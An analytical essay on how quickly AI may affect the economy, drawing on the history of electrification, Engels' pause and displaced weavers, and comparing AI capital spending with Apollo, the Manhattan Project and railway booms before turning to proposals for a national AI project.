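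Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known argument that AI will be similarly slow to affect the economy. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" claims that "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow (on the timescale of decades)", as quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. They divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies build products from it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. For example, a model that reads X-rays well must first become a product that hospitals can buy. Radiologists must learn when to trust it, and then hospitals, insurers and courts must settle who checks its results and who is liable for mistakes.

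Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can proceed. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank use factory electrification as the example for the last stage. Some necessary changes also require many parties to act together, and may hardly happen at all. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the drawbacks.

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The model had disappointed many people, and some took this as support for the essay, but Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed. They predict that effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change how credible their view is. They say the same about AI that improves itself, since a better design does not remove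 obstacles outside the system. When asked what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be pretty much like 2025.

They also pointed to a change in how AI companies work. OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as John Deere, which makes farm machinery, to help fit its models into their operations. OpenAI would not need to do this if a more capable model were enough by itself.

It is hard to dispute that AI affects the economy when people put it to use, and Narayanan and Kapoor call this part of their argument almost tautological. But a four-stage process does not have to take decades. That estimate depends on how slowly people and institutions complete each stage, and much of the support for it comes from technologies that needed new machinery and buildings.

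### Reasons AI could move faster

A mill owner who wanted steam power had to buy an engine and boiler, and a power company had to string wires to every customer. AI companies also need expensive equipment, but they can put it in a few data centres and rent it out to customers who already have phones, computers and internet connections. David's explanation for slow electrification also applies less well to office work. Old software and long contracts are real obstacles for an insurer, but it does not have to wait for a building to wear out before it changes how its staff handle claims.

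Successive general-purpose technologies have also taken less time to raise productivity. Steam took about 80 years by Crafts's estimate, and electricity about 40, counted from the first commercial power stations. Computing was quicker still, adding 0.68 percentage points a year to the growth of American output per hour from 1974 to 1990, more than steam added in Britain at any time. If computing is the right guide, AI could have its effect sooner than earlier technologies did, as *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) suggests. But this trend rests on only three technologies, and historians chose the starting dates afterwards.

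AI may also do some of the work of adoption, unlike an electric motor, which could not draw up a new floor plan for the factory. A language model can write the code that connects it to a company's old database, turn a manual into step-by-step instructions, and answer a new user's questions at any hour. If AI systems learn to redesign whole procedures, the redesign stage that slowed the gains from electricity could be much shorter for AI.

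This would help most when a company can reorganise without anyone else's permission. Faster adoption should therefore appear first in software firms, where a small team can change its methods and test the result, and much later in hospitals or air traffic control. New companies may also matter, since they can organise around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals.

### Users, firms and earnings

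OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In October 2025 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 800 million people, about a tenth of the world's population, were using ChatGPT each week. Steam engines and electric motors spread far more slowly.

Firms have moved more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of a large sample of firms, 3.7% said in autumn 2023 that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services, and by August 2025 the share was 9.7%. In November 2025 the bureau changed the question to cover AI in any business function, and the share jumped to almost twice its earlier level. Most of that jump came from the new wording, so combining the two series would exaggerate the growth in use. On the new question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*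 (2026). At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI in a little under five years.

Effects on earnings are rarer and, for now, are not becoming more common. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%.

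These measures move at different speeds because they require different amounts of change. A person who asks ChatGPT for one recipe in a week counts as a weekly user. A firm counts as an adopter if it uses AI in a single business function, even if most of its staff never touch it. AI raises a firm's earnings only if it saves or brings in more than it costs, and competition can force the firm to pass the savings on to customers through lower prices. The effect on national productivity depends on what share of all work AI improves, and by how much.

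Narayanan's slides include an early estimate that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that AI made those hours 25% more productive. At the same rate, people would have to use AI for 40% of working hours to raise productivity by 10%. These figures date from 2024 and are surely too low now, but the calculation still explains how hundreds of millions of people can use a technology that has barely any visible effect on GDP.

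Devine measures electrification by the share of factory power that electric motors supplied, so AI's share of working hours is a fairer comparison than its number of users. In 1889, six years after the first factory motor, electricity's share was about a quarter of 1%. AI's share was at least twice that within two years of ChatGPT's release, so AI has probably spread faster than electricity did at first.

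McKinsey's flat figure and the 2026 survey in which nine in ten executives saw no effect on productivity both suggest that reorganisation has not kept up, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The two surveys covered different questions and different firms, so their results do not conflict. But a company that began to scale up agents this year may not have had time to earn anything from them. If earnings are still flat after several more years of wide use, the case for a long delay will be much stronger. So far, the evidence that AI is spreading quickly is clearer than the evidence that its economic effects will take decades.

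### Engels' pause

Wages lagged behind output. In 2009 the economic historian Robert Allen coined the name "Engels' pause" for the early decades of the nineteenth century, after Friedrich Engels, who had accused industrialists of growing rich on their workers' misery. In the most often quoted figures from Allen's work, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12%. On his account, profits took a growing share of national income, and wages began to keep pace with productivity only after the middle of the century. Economists including Carl Benedikt Frey, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have treated the episode as a warning about AI.

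Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, checked the warning against newer data and found a much smaller gap between growth in output per worker and growth in real wages. Allen's own price index gives a rise in real wages of 18%, rather than the 12% that came from another historian's index. Output per worker rose by about 38%, not 46%, according to the latest estimates, from Broadberry and his co-authors. Two other studies put the rise in real wages at 35% and 46.5%, which would nearly close the gap or reverse it. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer those two studies, so his argument does not depend on them.

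The gap between output and wages also depends on the dates chosen. Between 1770 and 1820, both grew slowly and stayed close, with output per worker rising by 16% and real wages by 12%. Wages fell behind during the 1820s and 1830s but had made up most of the gap by 1850, so a comparison that stops in 1840 measures it near its widest.

Historians also disagree about which prices to use to adjust wages. If a spinner's wage stays at ten shillings while the price of cloth halves, her employer has to sell twice as much cloth to pay her, so her wage has doubled when measured in cloth. But if she spends most of it on bread, and the price of bread hasn't changed, she is hardly better off. Something like this happened in Britain, where cotton goods became much cheaper while the cost of living fell less.

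Allen adjusted wages for the cost of living, which shows what workers could buy. To find labour's share of national income, Crafts argues, wages need to be adjusted with the prices of everything the economy produced:

Labour's share = (w/p) ÷ (Y/L)

Here w is the average money wage, p is the price level for the whole economy, Y is real output and L is the number of workers. If real wages (w/p) grow as fast as output per worker (Y/L), labour's share stays the same. Allen estimated that labour's share fell from 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860. Crafts estimates that it rose slightly, to 60%. He agrees that profits grew, from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but finds that the share going to landowners' rents fell, rather than the share going to wages.

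Crafts concludes that real wages rose little because output per worker grew slowly, by less than 0.4% a year in the sixty years after 1770. Britain's population was also growing quickly, and he calculates that in earlier times this growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter, so even a small rise was a good result.

Crafts makes a strong case, based on labour's share of income, that employers probably did not gain at workers' expense. But living standards still rose slowly on his preferred figures, which show families' real earnings growing by only 12% in fifty years.

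### How both sides use the pause

People who worry about AI cite Engels' pause because it suggests that a technology can make a country richer while a generation of workers gains little. They include some who want faster innovation. James Pethokoukis, who writes *Faster, Please!*, cited the pause in the Washington Post in August 2025 to warn that voters might not tolerate such a delay again.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, criticised him that December in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, which calls the usual story "at best contested and, at worst, simply wrong". It cites research that found labour's share of income changed little after 1820, and blames war debts and bad harvests for some of the hardship. It also argues that productivity grew too slowly to create much new output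 for anyone to capture.

ITIF's claim that productivity grew slowly is well supported, but it weakens ITIF's reassurance about AI. If steam had barely raised output by 1830, those decades cannot show how workers fare when a technology raises output quickly. Allen, who named the wage pause more than a century after Engels died, based it on estimates of wages and output. Engels's politics therefore don't affect whether it happened, though ITIF tells readers to distrust the idea because it came from Engels, whose followers it blames for immense suffering.

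*Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (Schlott, 2026), published in November 2026 by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, appeals to the longer record. Its full title adds that technology "makes lives better, not worse". That is plainly true of industrialisation over two centuries, but a worker who loses a trade at forty needs to know what will happen in the next ten years, which can't be predicted from a long-run average.

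In her June 2026 Financial Times article *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, Sarah O'Connor doubts that either side should be looking at wage statistics. The data are patchy, and even perfect figures would be a poor guide to how wages will behave now, because Britain then had no universal suffrage, legal trade unions or modern welfare state. Many of the period's bitterest conflicts were also about hours, child labour and independence, which a real-wage index doesn't measure.

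Her objection is the most persuasive in this debate. Laws and institutions affect how employers and workers divide the gains from a technology, and those laws and institutions have changed more since 1820 than the economics of machinery has. Britain's experience shows that wages can grow slowly during industrialisation, but it does not show that another pause in wage growth has to happen or how long it would last.

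### Trades that disappeared

Averages can also hide heavy losses in particular trades. The Luddites, textile workers who smashed machines, were most active in 1811 and 1812. Historians connect their revolt with rising prices and falling wages, according to the World Economic Forum (2014), and more than a hundred of them were hanged or transported to Australia. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* adds that the government sent about 12,000 soldiers and made machine-breaking a capital offence.

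Crafts estimates that steam was adding only 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth when the Luddites were breaking machines. Many of those machines were stocking frames, which knitters worked by hand. Workers can therefore lose pay and independence long before a technology visibly affects national output. Brian Merchant, who wrote a sympathetic history of the Luddites, makes a similar point about AI in a podcast, Bateman and Merchant (2026). He has interviewed hundreds of workers whose jobs AI has disrupted, and he says employers are using it as leverage to deskill them. This could happen even if AI never raised productivity much.

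How such workers fare depends on whether they can find other work. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* compares hand spinners with handweavers. From the 1770s, spinning machines took work from people who spun yarn at home, but the machines also made yarn cheap and plentiful, which raised demand for weavers. Many spinners moved into weaving. Power looms arrived about a generation later, and each could produce as much as 10 to 20 handweavers. The new factories needed relatively few people, and no neighbouring trade was growing fast enough to employ the displaced weavers. Weavers' average pay in the cotton industry fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to less than 100 in 1820, before adjusting for prices.

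In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later, in a new chapter of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he accepted that machinery could harm workers even as it raised the country's net income.

Spinners had a harder time than the comparison suggests. O'Connor cites research by Benjamin Schneider, who found that machines eliminated hand spinning in little more than fifty years, after it had employed nearly one in six women and children. Many of the women could find only seasonal and insecure farm work, and some found none. Spinners in the cotton districts may have moved into weaving while women elsewhere had no similar work to turn to, so new jobs in the industry did not necessarily go to the people who had lost the old ones.

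### The jobs people would move into

The weavers lost their livelihoods because machines took over weaving, which had previously absorbed displaced workers. Some economists think AI could take over such alternative occupations on a much larger scale. A power loom could only weave, so it did not threaten other occupations. A single AI model can write advertisements, draft contracts and program computers, and an improvement in one skill often comes with improvements in the others. A copywriter who retrains as a programmer may therefore find that the same model is already being used for programming.

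Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Knowable Magazine that artificial general intelligence could perform any cognitive task and might leave few economic roles that only people can fill. People might still find work, but their wages could fall a long way. If an AI system can do an hour of someone's work for two dollars, an employer has little reason to pay a person more than that to do it.

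This argument requires AI to be broad, cheap and quick to spread. It is much weaker for physical and personal work, such as Kishtainy's examples of poaching eggs, cutting hair and soothing a crying toddler, and he notes that much of the economy is physical. New technologies have also created tasks for people, from operating telephones to designing software, and from the later nineteenth century onwards these new tasks did more to raise wages. David Autor, an economist at MIT, hopes that AI will let workers without long training take on jobs now reserved for experts. In one study he cites, clinicians with no experience of lung ultrasound used an AI tool to capture good images. His colleague Simon Johnson compares this with the rise of nurse practitioners, who do much of the work that American patients once needed a doctor for.

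The employment evidence from 2026 partly supports each side. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen track jobs by how much of the work AI can do. Their August update found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% below that of their peers. But its title begins "No Widespread Displacement", and most firms in the executives' survey also reported no change in employment.

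One would expect a loss concentrated among young workers if AI were doing the simpler tasks companies usually give beginners. Employers can cut back by hiring fewer people without dismissing anyone, so the effect would appear first among people looking for a first job. Higher interest rates and earlier overhiring by technology companies could produce some of the same pattern, so it is hard to know how much of the 19% is due to AI.

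The gap also doesn't show whether AI is closing off the jobs that people would otherwise move into. To find out, researchers would have to follow the young people who did not become programmers or customer service agents. If most of them found comparable work, they would resemble the spinners who took up weaving. Korinek's fear would look much more plausible if they kept moving into occupations where AI then reduced hiring too, or if they ended up in worse-paid jobs that AI could not yet do.

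## Apollo as a measure of spending

Journalists often use Apollo to convey how much companies are spending on AI. TechRadar compares nearly $1.6 trillion of investment in AI since 2013 with $250–300 billion for Apollo, adjusted for inflation. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, the Wall Street Journal compared the $670 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta then planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026 with earlier projects. The Journal ranked it above Apollo, the railway building of the 1850s and the interstate highways as a share of American output.

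Al Jazeera's *Visualising AI spending* traces the $1.6 trillion to Stanford University's AI Index, which counted corporate investment worldwide from 2013 to 2024. That total includes takeovers, which can change who owns a company without anything new being built. The Journal's figure, by contrast, covers one year's spending plans at four companies.

### Three ways to count

The simplest measure is a programme's total spending, adjusted for inflation. A second is spending in the most expensive year as a share of that year's GDP, which shows how large the effort was at its height. A third is the sum of the yearly shares of GDP over the whole programme, so a project that took 0.5% of GDP for six years would have cost 3% of one year's GDP.

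These methods can rank the same projects differently. In *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz estimates that American railway spending peaked at $18 billion in 1870 and Apollo spending at $59 billion in 1966, both in 2025 dollars. But the economy was much smaller in 1870, so railway spending was 6.0% of that year's economy, while Apollo spending was 0.7% of the economy in 1966.

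His percentages are only rough. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) found that Apollo and the Manhattan Project each peaked at 0.4% of GDP, although Apollo cost over four times as much in total ($98 billion compared with $22 billion, in 2008 dollars).

Apollo's total cost is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service started from NASA's figure of $19.4 billion in the money of the time. Its estimate, in 2008 dollars, would be roughly $150 billion in 2025 dollars, because American prices rose by about half over that period. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives $309 billion. It counts $25.8 billion of original spending, including facilities, salaries and overheads, and adjusts it with an index of aerospace costs, which have risen faster than prices in general. The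 original records are also inconsistent, and Casey Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* quotes notes from a meeting about the costs that describe discrepancies of 15% to 20%.

In a spreadsheet for the Society, Dreier also calculates that a programme would have had to cost $655 billion in 2020 to match Apollo's share of the economy. American output was about $21 trillion that year, so Apollo's total cost was about 3% of one year's output.

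### Working out the figure for AI

Tom's Hardware put the four companies' planned capital expenditure for 2026 at about $725 billion after they reported first-quarter earnings. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that by the end of October, Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. The total is $720–740 billion, with a midpoint of $730 billion.

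Tunguz gives American output as $30.5 trillion in 2025. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), output before adjusting for inflation grew at an annual rate of 6.2% in the third quarter. Growth of 5% or 6% for the year would bring 2026 output to about $32 trillion, and $730 billion is 2.3% of that.

| Project | Total at recent prices | Share of US output in the peak year | Whole programme as a share of one year's output |
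|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | about $33 billion | 0.4% | about 1% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $150–309 billion | 0.4% | about 3% |
| US railways, 1850s | no comparable figure | at least 2.9% | about 29% |
| AI, four companies | $730 billion in 2026 alone | 2.3% | 3.6% for 2025 and 2026 |

The railway figures come from a College of William & Mary working paper, quoted by the forum user tripletao, which estimates that railway investment contributed 2.93% of GDP in the 1850s and 4.31% between 1848 and 1854. Tripletao notes that the second figure may include investment from earlier years. Liaquat Ahamed, who has written a book about the American railway boom of the 1870s, puts that boom at 2% to 3% of GDP in an article for Fortune (2026). AI spending in 2026 is therefore comparable to spending in the railway booms, but the Journal's claim that it is larger than in the 1850s boom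 is doubtful.

AI is clearly ahead of Apollo in peak-year spending. One year of AI spending also exceeds Apollo's entire cost after adjusting for inflation. As a share of output, that year is smaller, at 2.3% compared with about 3% for all of Apollo, but adding the roughly $410 billion that the four companies spent in 2025 puts AI ahead. The totals are still hard to compare because AI spending is continuing long after Apollo ended. Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about a trillion dollars in 2027.

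### Overseas data centres and Amazon's warehouses

The 2.3% figure is worldwide spending divided by American output. If about 70% of large cloud companies' capital expenditure takes place in the United States, as Epoch AI assumes, the American share is $511 billion, or 1.6% of output. Analysts at the research firm TS Lombard estimated about 2%, because they expected the United States to account for more than 80% of an $800 billion world total (Roeloffs, 2026, *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*).

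Some of the money also has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses and delivery vehicles. In the third quarter, its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending. If that proportion holds all year, excluding the rest of Amazon lowers the American share to about 1.4% of output, which is still more than three times Apollo's share in its peak year. AWS also runs ordinary websites and databases, so the figure for AI alone is lower still.

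The estimate is too low in other ways, because it leaves out every other company that builds data centres and the spending of Meta's partners on projects in Louisiana and Texas. Those projects are expected to cost $41 billion, but Meta has only a 20% stake and will lease the buildings when they are ready, so its partners pay most of the construction cost. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* counts all American investment in data centres, computers and software and gets 3.5% of GDP, though this includes a lot of software unrelated to AI.

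None of these percentages measures how much AI adds to GDP. Many of the chips come from abroad, and imports do not count as American output. The economist James Hamilton notes in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that, for this reason, the net contribution of AI investment was smaller than the spending.

### What Apollo's budget could buy in computing power

Berg and Ho estimated what a national AI project could do with spending on this scale in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (July 2025). They imagined that the US government would start the project, pool private companies' computing resources, and spend a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak. They put that share at 0.4% for the Manhattan Project ($122 billion a year) and 0.8% for Apollo ($244 billion a year).

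The 0.8% covers all of NASA. According to the Congressional Research Service, Apollo received $3.0 billion of the agency's $4.5 billion in 1966, so if Apollo's share was 0.4%, NASA's was about 0.6%. A project that matched Apollo's share alone would have about half of Berg and Ho's larger budget.

They measured computing in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Their calculation for three years of spending at $244 billion was:

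$244 billion × 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The factor of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the money for costs other than hardware. The first bracket adds up three years of purchases, with each dollar buying 30% more computing every year. An Nvidia H100 chip at the time performed about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second per dollar of its price, and a 100-day training run lasts 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds. Berg and Ho assumed the chips would average 40% of their top speed. The final factor of 2 reflects the use of less precise numbers, which doubles the speed.

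They also extrapolated Nvidia's sales and estimated that the United States could have the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips, enough for 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. From the two results, they concluded that a project could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. The run would use about 10,000 times as much computing as training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and Berg and Ho thought that gas-fired plants already planned for 2027 could supply it.

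The estimate assumes that political support lasts and chips keep arriving. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply, and a national project might buy enough chips to push up prices. Developers also have to do smaller trial runs before a very large one, and more money may not speed these up much. Berg and Ho were not predicting or recommending such a project.

The four companies are now spending about three times the larger budget, but they divide it among themselves and use much of the equipment to serve customers. Berg and Ho calculated that pooling American computing resources would alone give the largest project four to five times as much computing power. A government that wanted such a run might therefore find it harder to bring the companies together than to fund it. The calculation covers the size of a training run but not what the trained model could do, so it leaves open whether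 the system would justify the effort.

### Public money and private money

Comparing AI with Apollo conveys how hard companies are working to build AI. Apollo took 2.2% of federal spending in its peak year, and AI spending is now straining the finances of some of the richest companies in the world. Fitzgerald reports that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion. It was negative in the third quarter at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. According to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), Alphabet has borrowed money and plans to raise another $85 billion by issuing shares.

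But the two efforts work differently in ways that the sums barely show. Congress paid for Apollo, the government was its only customer, and everyone could tell when astronauts had landed on the Moon and come home. NASA's 1973 budget proposal said that Apollo had accomplished its objectives and needed no more funding. AI companies have no comparable end point, and their investors want a profit. Amazon told investors in October that AWS could reach a trillion dollars in revenue within five to ten years.

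AI companies also have to keep replacing their equipment. Servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter, and the company expects them to last six years. If the computing a dollar buys grows 30% a year, as Berg and Ho assume, it would be almost five times as much after six years. A company that stopped buying chips would fall behind long before its old ones wore out. NASA used most of its rockets only once, but it didn't have to earn back what they cost.

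### Whether the money shows that the science is sound

Heavy spending on AI is not good evidence that AI will succeed, even though Apollo spent heavily and succeeded. In the Congressional Research Service's third case, energy research, the US government spent $118 billion in 2008 dollars between 1974 and 2008. This was more than it spent on Apollo, but people generally regard the results as less successful. Falling oil prices were part of the reason, so the disappointment does not show that the science was wrong. Large budgets can also be a sign of difficulty, as with the Manhattan Project, which cost about 15 times its original estimate.

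Private spending may be better evidence, because companies risk their own money and can examine the technology closely. Railways and telecoms partly support this, since both technologies worked. ITIF (2020) reports a study which found that American GDP in 1890 would have been 24.8% lower without railways. But investors were often wrong about which lines to build. Dame Magazine's *Explain This* (2026) reports that one company built a line two miles from a competitor's, between the same two places. The Union Pacific added a nine-mile loop in Nebraska solely to claim another $144,000 in expenses.

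American telecoms companies raised their annual investment from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. In 2002, when the industry crashed, customers were using only 2.7% of the fibre-optic lines. The fibre worked as well as engineers had promised, but the companies had built far more of it than anyone needed at the time.

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, cited railways and the dotcom boom in a June 2026 warning about AI. The bank said such breakthroughs "attracted capital in excess of what commercial returns could ultimately justify", as quoted by Metal Radar. It chose episodes in which the technology worked, so its list doesn't measure how often investors fund technology that never works. Railway investors could see trains running before they bought shares. AI investors can already see useful products, but some are also betting on artificial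 general intelligence, which may require discoveries that nobody has made.

Competition can also lead well-informed companies to spend too much. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the same bank, models AI as a contest in which the winner takes most of the market. For example, if two companies each spend $40 billion for an even chance at a market worth $100 billion, each can expect to gain $10 billion. Both therefore go ahead, although one could have served the market for half the combined cost. Their spending shows that they think the market is valuable, but some of that spending comes from fear of losing to the other.

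Sales are better evidence that AI is useful. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter, and that Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. These results do not show that revenue will cover more than $700 billion of investment a year, and investors have doubts. The four companies lost a combined $900 billion in market value after reporting their third-quarter results. A crash would not show that the technology had failed, since trains kept running after many railway investors lost their money.

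## Apollo as a model of an engineering project

Money helped NASA land astronauts on the Moon eight years after Kennedy asked Congress for the commitment, but so did having a goal it could test and a way of dividing the work. People who propose an Apollo programme or a Manhattan Project for AI usually want that kind of organisation as well as the budget, so their case depends on whether anyone could organise AI research the same way.

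### What made a landing possible by 1969

Haigh (2019), in *Hey Google, What's a Moonshot?*, points out how little NASA had done when Kennedy spoke in May 1961. It had managed 15 minutes of human spaceflight, and its managers had not decided whether to launch a complete spacecraft or assemble one in Earth orbit. But they did not need new physics to compare the plans. Newton's laws gave them the flight paths, and an equation that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903 told them how much propellant each manoeuvre would take:

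Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the change in the rocket's speed, vₑ is the speed of the exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are the rocket's mass before and after the burn. A spacecraft in Earth orbit must gain about 3.1 kilometres a second to reach the Moon. If the exhaust leaves a hydrogen-burning engine at 4.1 kilometres a second, m₀/m₁ is e^(3.1/4.1), or about 2.1, so a little over half the mass in orbit has to be propellant for that one burn. Calculations like this let engineers work out how big a rocket they needed long before they had one.

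Haigh, a historian of computing, argues that nobody can schedule a project that depends on fundamental breakthroughs. NASA spent its money on making existing technologies more powerful, smaller or more reliable, and when two methods would work, it chose the better-proven and more expensive one. The fixed date also helped managers plan, because they could work back from the launch to the dates by which contractors had to design, order and deliver thousands of subsystems.

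By late 1962, NASA had picked all its major spacecraft contractors and settled on lunar orbit rendezvous, in which a small lander leaves the main spacecraft in lunar orbit and later returns to it (NASA, 2023). This plan made the work easier to divide. NASA's *Apollo Chronology* records that Grumman won the lander contract that November, and that Beech Aircraft had already taken on the spacecraft's storage tanks. NASA could also test the main spacecraft without the lander, on a smaller rocket than the Saturn V that eventually carried both.

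George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft programme, explained in *What Made Apollo a Success?* that another reason the contractors could work separately was that NASA kept the connections between complex machines as few as possible. Only about 100 wires joined the spacecraft to the Saturn rocket, so one person could understand all of them and work out what a change on either side would do. Low guessed that with ten times as many wires, the job would have needed a hundred or even a thousand times as many people.

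Low credited the spacecraft's reliability mostly to testing. Engineers dropped command modules onto land 48 times and into water 52 times. They also shook and heated components that were otherwise ready to install. About 5% failed the vibration tests and 10% failed the temperature tests. Low thought that if those parts had failed in flight, NASA would probably still have been waiting for its first landing.

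The flights built up to the landing in steps. Mercury carried one astronaut at a time from 1961 to 1963, and in 1965 and 1966 Gemini's two-person crews practised spacewalks and meeting another craft in orbit. NASA then planned each Apollo flight to gain as much new experience as the equipment and crews could handle. The first Saturn V flew almost perfectly on Apollo 4, but Apollo 6 repeated the test and exposed serious defects in the rocket. Apollo 8 went around the Moon without a lander because the lander was late. Apollo 9 tested the lander in Earth orbit, and Apollo 10 took it to the Moon and did nearly everything except land. That left the Apollo 11 crew with only the descent, the landing, the work on the surface and the ascent to perfect.

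The schedule contributed to a fatal accident in January 1967, when three astronauts died in a fire in their capsule during a ground test. NASA flew no crews for the next 20 months. The flight controller Gene Kranz told his team afterwards that they had been "too gung-ho about the schedule". Even so, the step-by-step approach worked because engineers could check the result of every step and could usually learn from a failure what to fix.

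### "Moonshot" in Silicon Valley

Technology companies have given the word "moonshot" almost the opposite meaning. Haigh's main example is Astro Teller, whose title at X, a research subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, was "Captain of Moonshots". Teller advised his teams to spend the first part of any project trying to prove that it could not succeed. X designed a cargo airship, for instance, but abandoned it after estimating that the first one would cost $200 million. NASA could not drop the Moon landing when it became expensive, and nobody expected it to earn a profit.

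Haigh slightly overstates the difference, since he also says that NASA's milestones resembled the step-by-step methods of modern technology firms. But he is right that the two kinds of project end differently. X could count its airship as a useful lesson, whereas NASA would have failed if it had abandoned the landing.

In Haigh's view, these firms really took their model from ARPANET, the government network that grew into the internet. It linked its first four sites in 1969 and received less than a thousandth of Apollo's funding. Its builders had justified it as a way to log in to distant computers, but email turned out to be what people wanted. AI companies spend on Apollo's scale, but their method is closer to ARPANET's. They release a model, see what customers do with it, and use what they learn in the next one.

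Hassabis's early description of DeepMind as an Apollo programme falls somewhere between the two. Like NASA, DeepMind had a single mission, which the International Business Times reported as "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else". But no one can set a deadline for solving everything else, and people would disagree about when DeepMind had solved intelligence.

### Proposals for a national project

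In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in MeriTalk). The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain.

Two months later, *Memos to the President*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, went further and called for several such programmes at once. One would be a computing cluster on a military base in the capital region, under a general. The think tank argued that pursuing different approaches in parallel would improve the chances of success, and that the country could afford this because AGI is "not a pure hardware game". The first argument is sound, and the Manhattan Project developed both uranium and plutonium bombs. The second is less convincing now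 that four companies spend more on AI infrastructure in a year than Apollo cost in total.

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accept a very large national programme but want it to follow Apollo. Matt Chessen is a former American diplomat, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They object that the Manhattan Project was secret, military and devoted to a single weapon. They think a secret AGI programme would concentrate power and lose the public's trust, as nuclear power did because people associated it with bombs. It could also start a militarised race with China, which builds power stations much faster than the United States. Apollo was civilian and public, and its technologies had both civilian and military uses.

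Their programme would bring AI into schools and small businesses, fund research that companies neglect, test systems for safety, collect data on how experts solve problems, and expand the electricity supply. Many of these may be good policies, but they have little to do with how NASA reached the Moon. Apollo's managers could work back from one goal, but a programme to spread AI through American society would have dozens. Chessen and Martell also compare their plan to the offices that brought new farming methods to American farmers, and that comparison fits better.

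They also make Apollo sound less like a race than it was. Kennedy chose the Moon to beat the Soviet Union, and Haigh thinks political support faded once the race was won. He agrees that Apollo had useful by-products, including early demand that cut the price of a microchip from about $1,000 to about $20. But he thinks a quarter of the money would have done more for technology if Congress had given it to the National Science Foundation.

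On 24 November 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort with the Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition". The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), released the same day, calls it "Inspired by the legacy of the Apollo Program". The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data in one AI platform that can automate experiments. Genesis does not aim to build AGI.

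According to the National Energy Technology Laboratory, the mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. This goal has a number and a deadline, as Kennedy's did. But economists have no agreed measure of scientific productivity, let alone of impact, so supporters and critics could look at the same laboratories in 2035 and disagree about whether the mission had succeeded.

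### Five differences, seven years on

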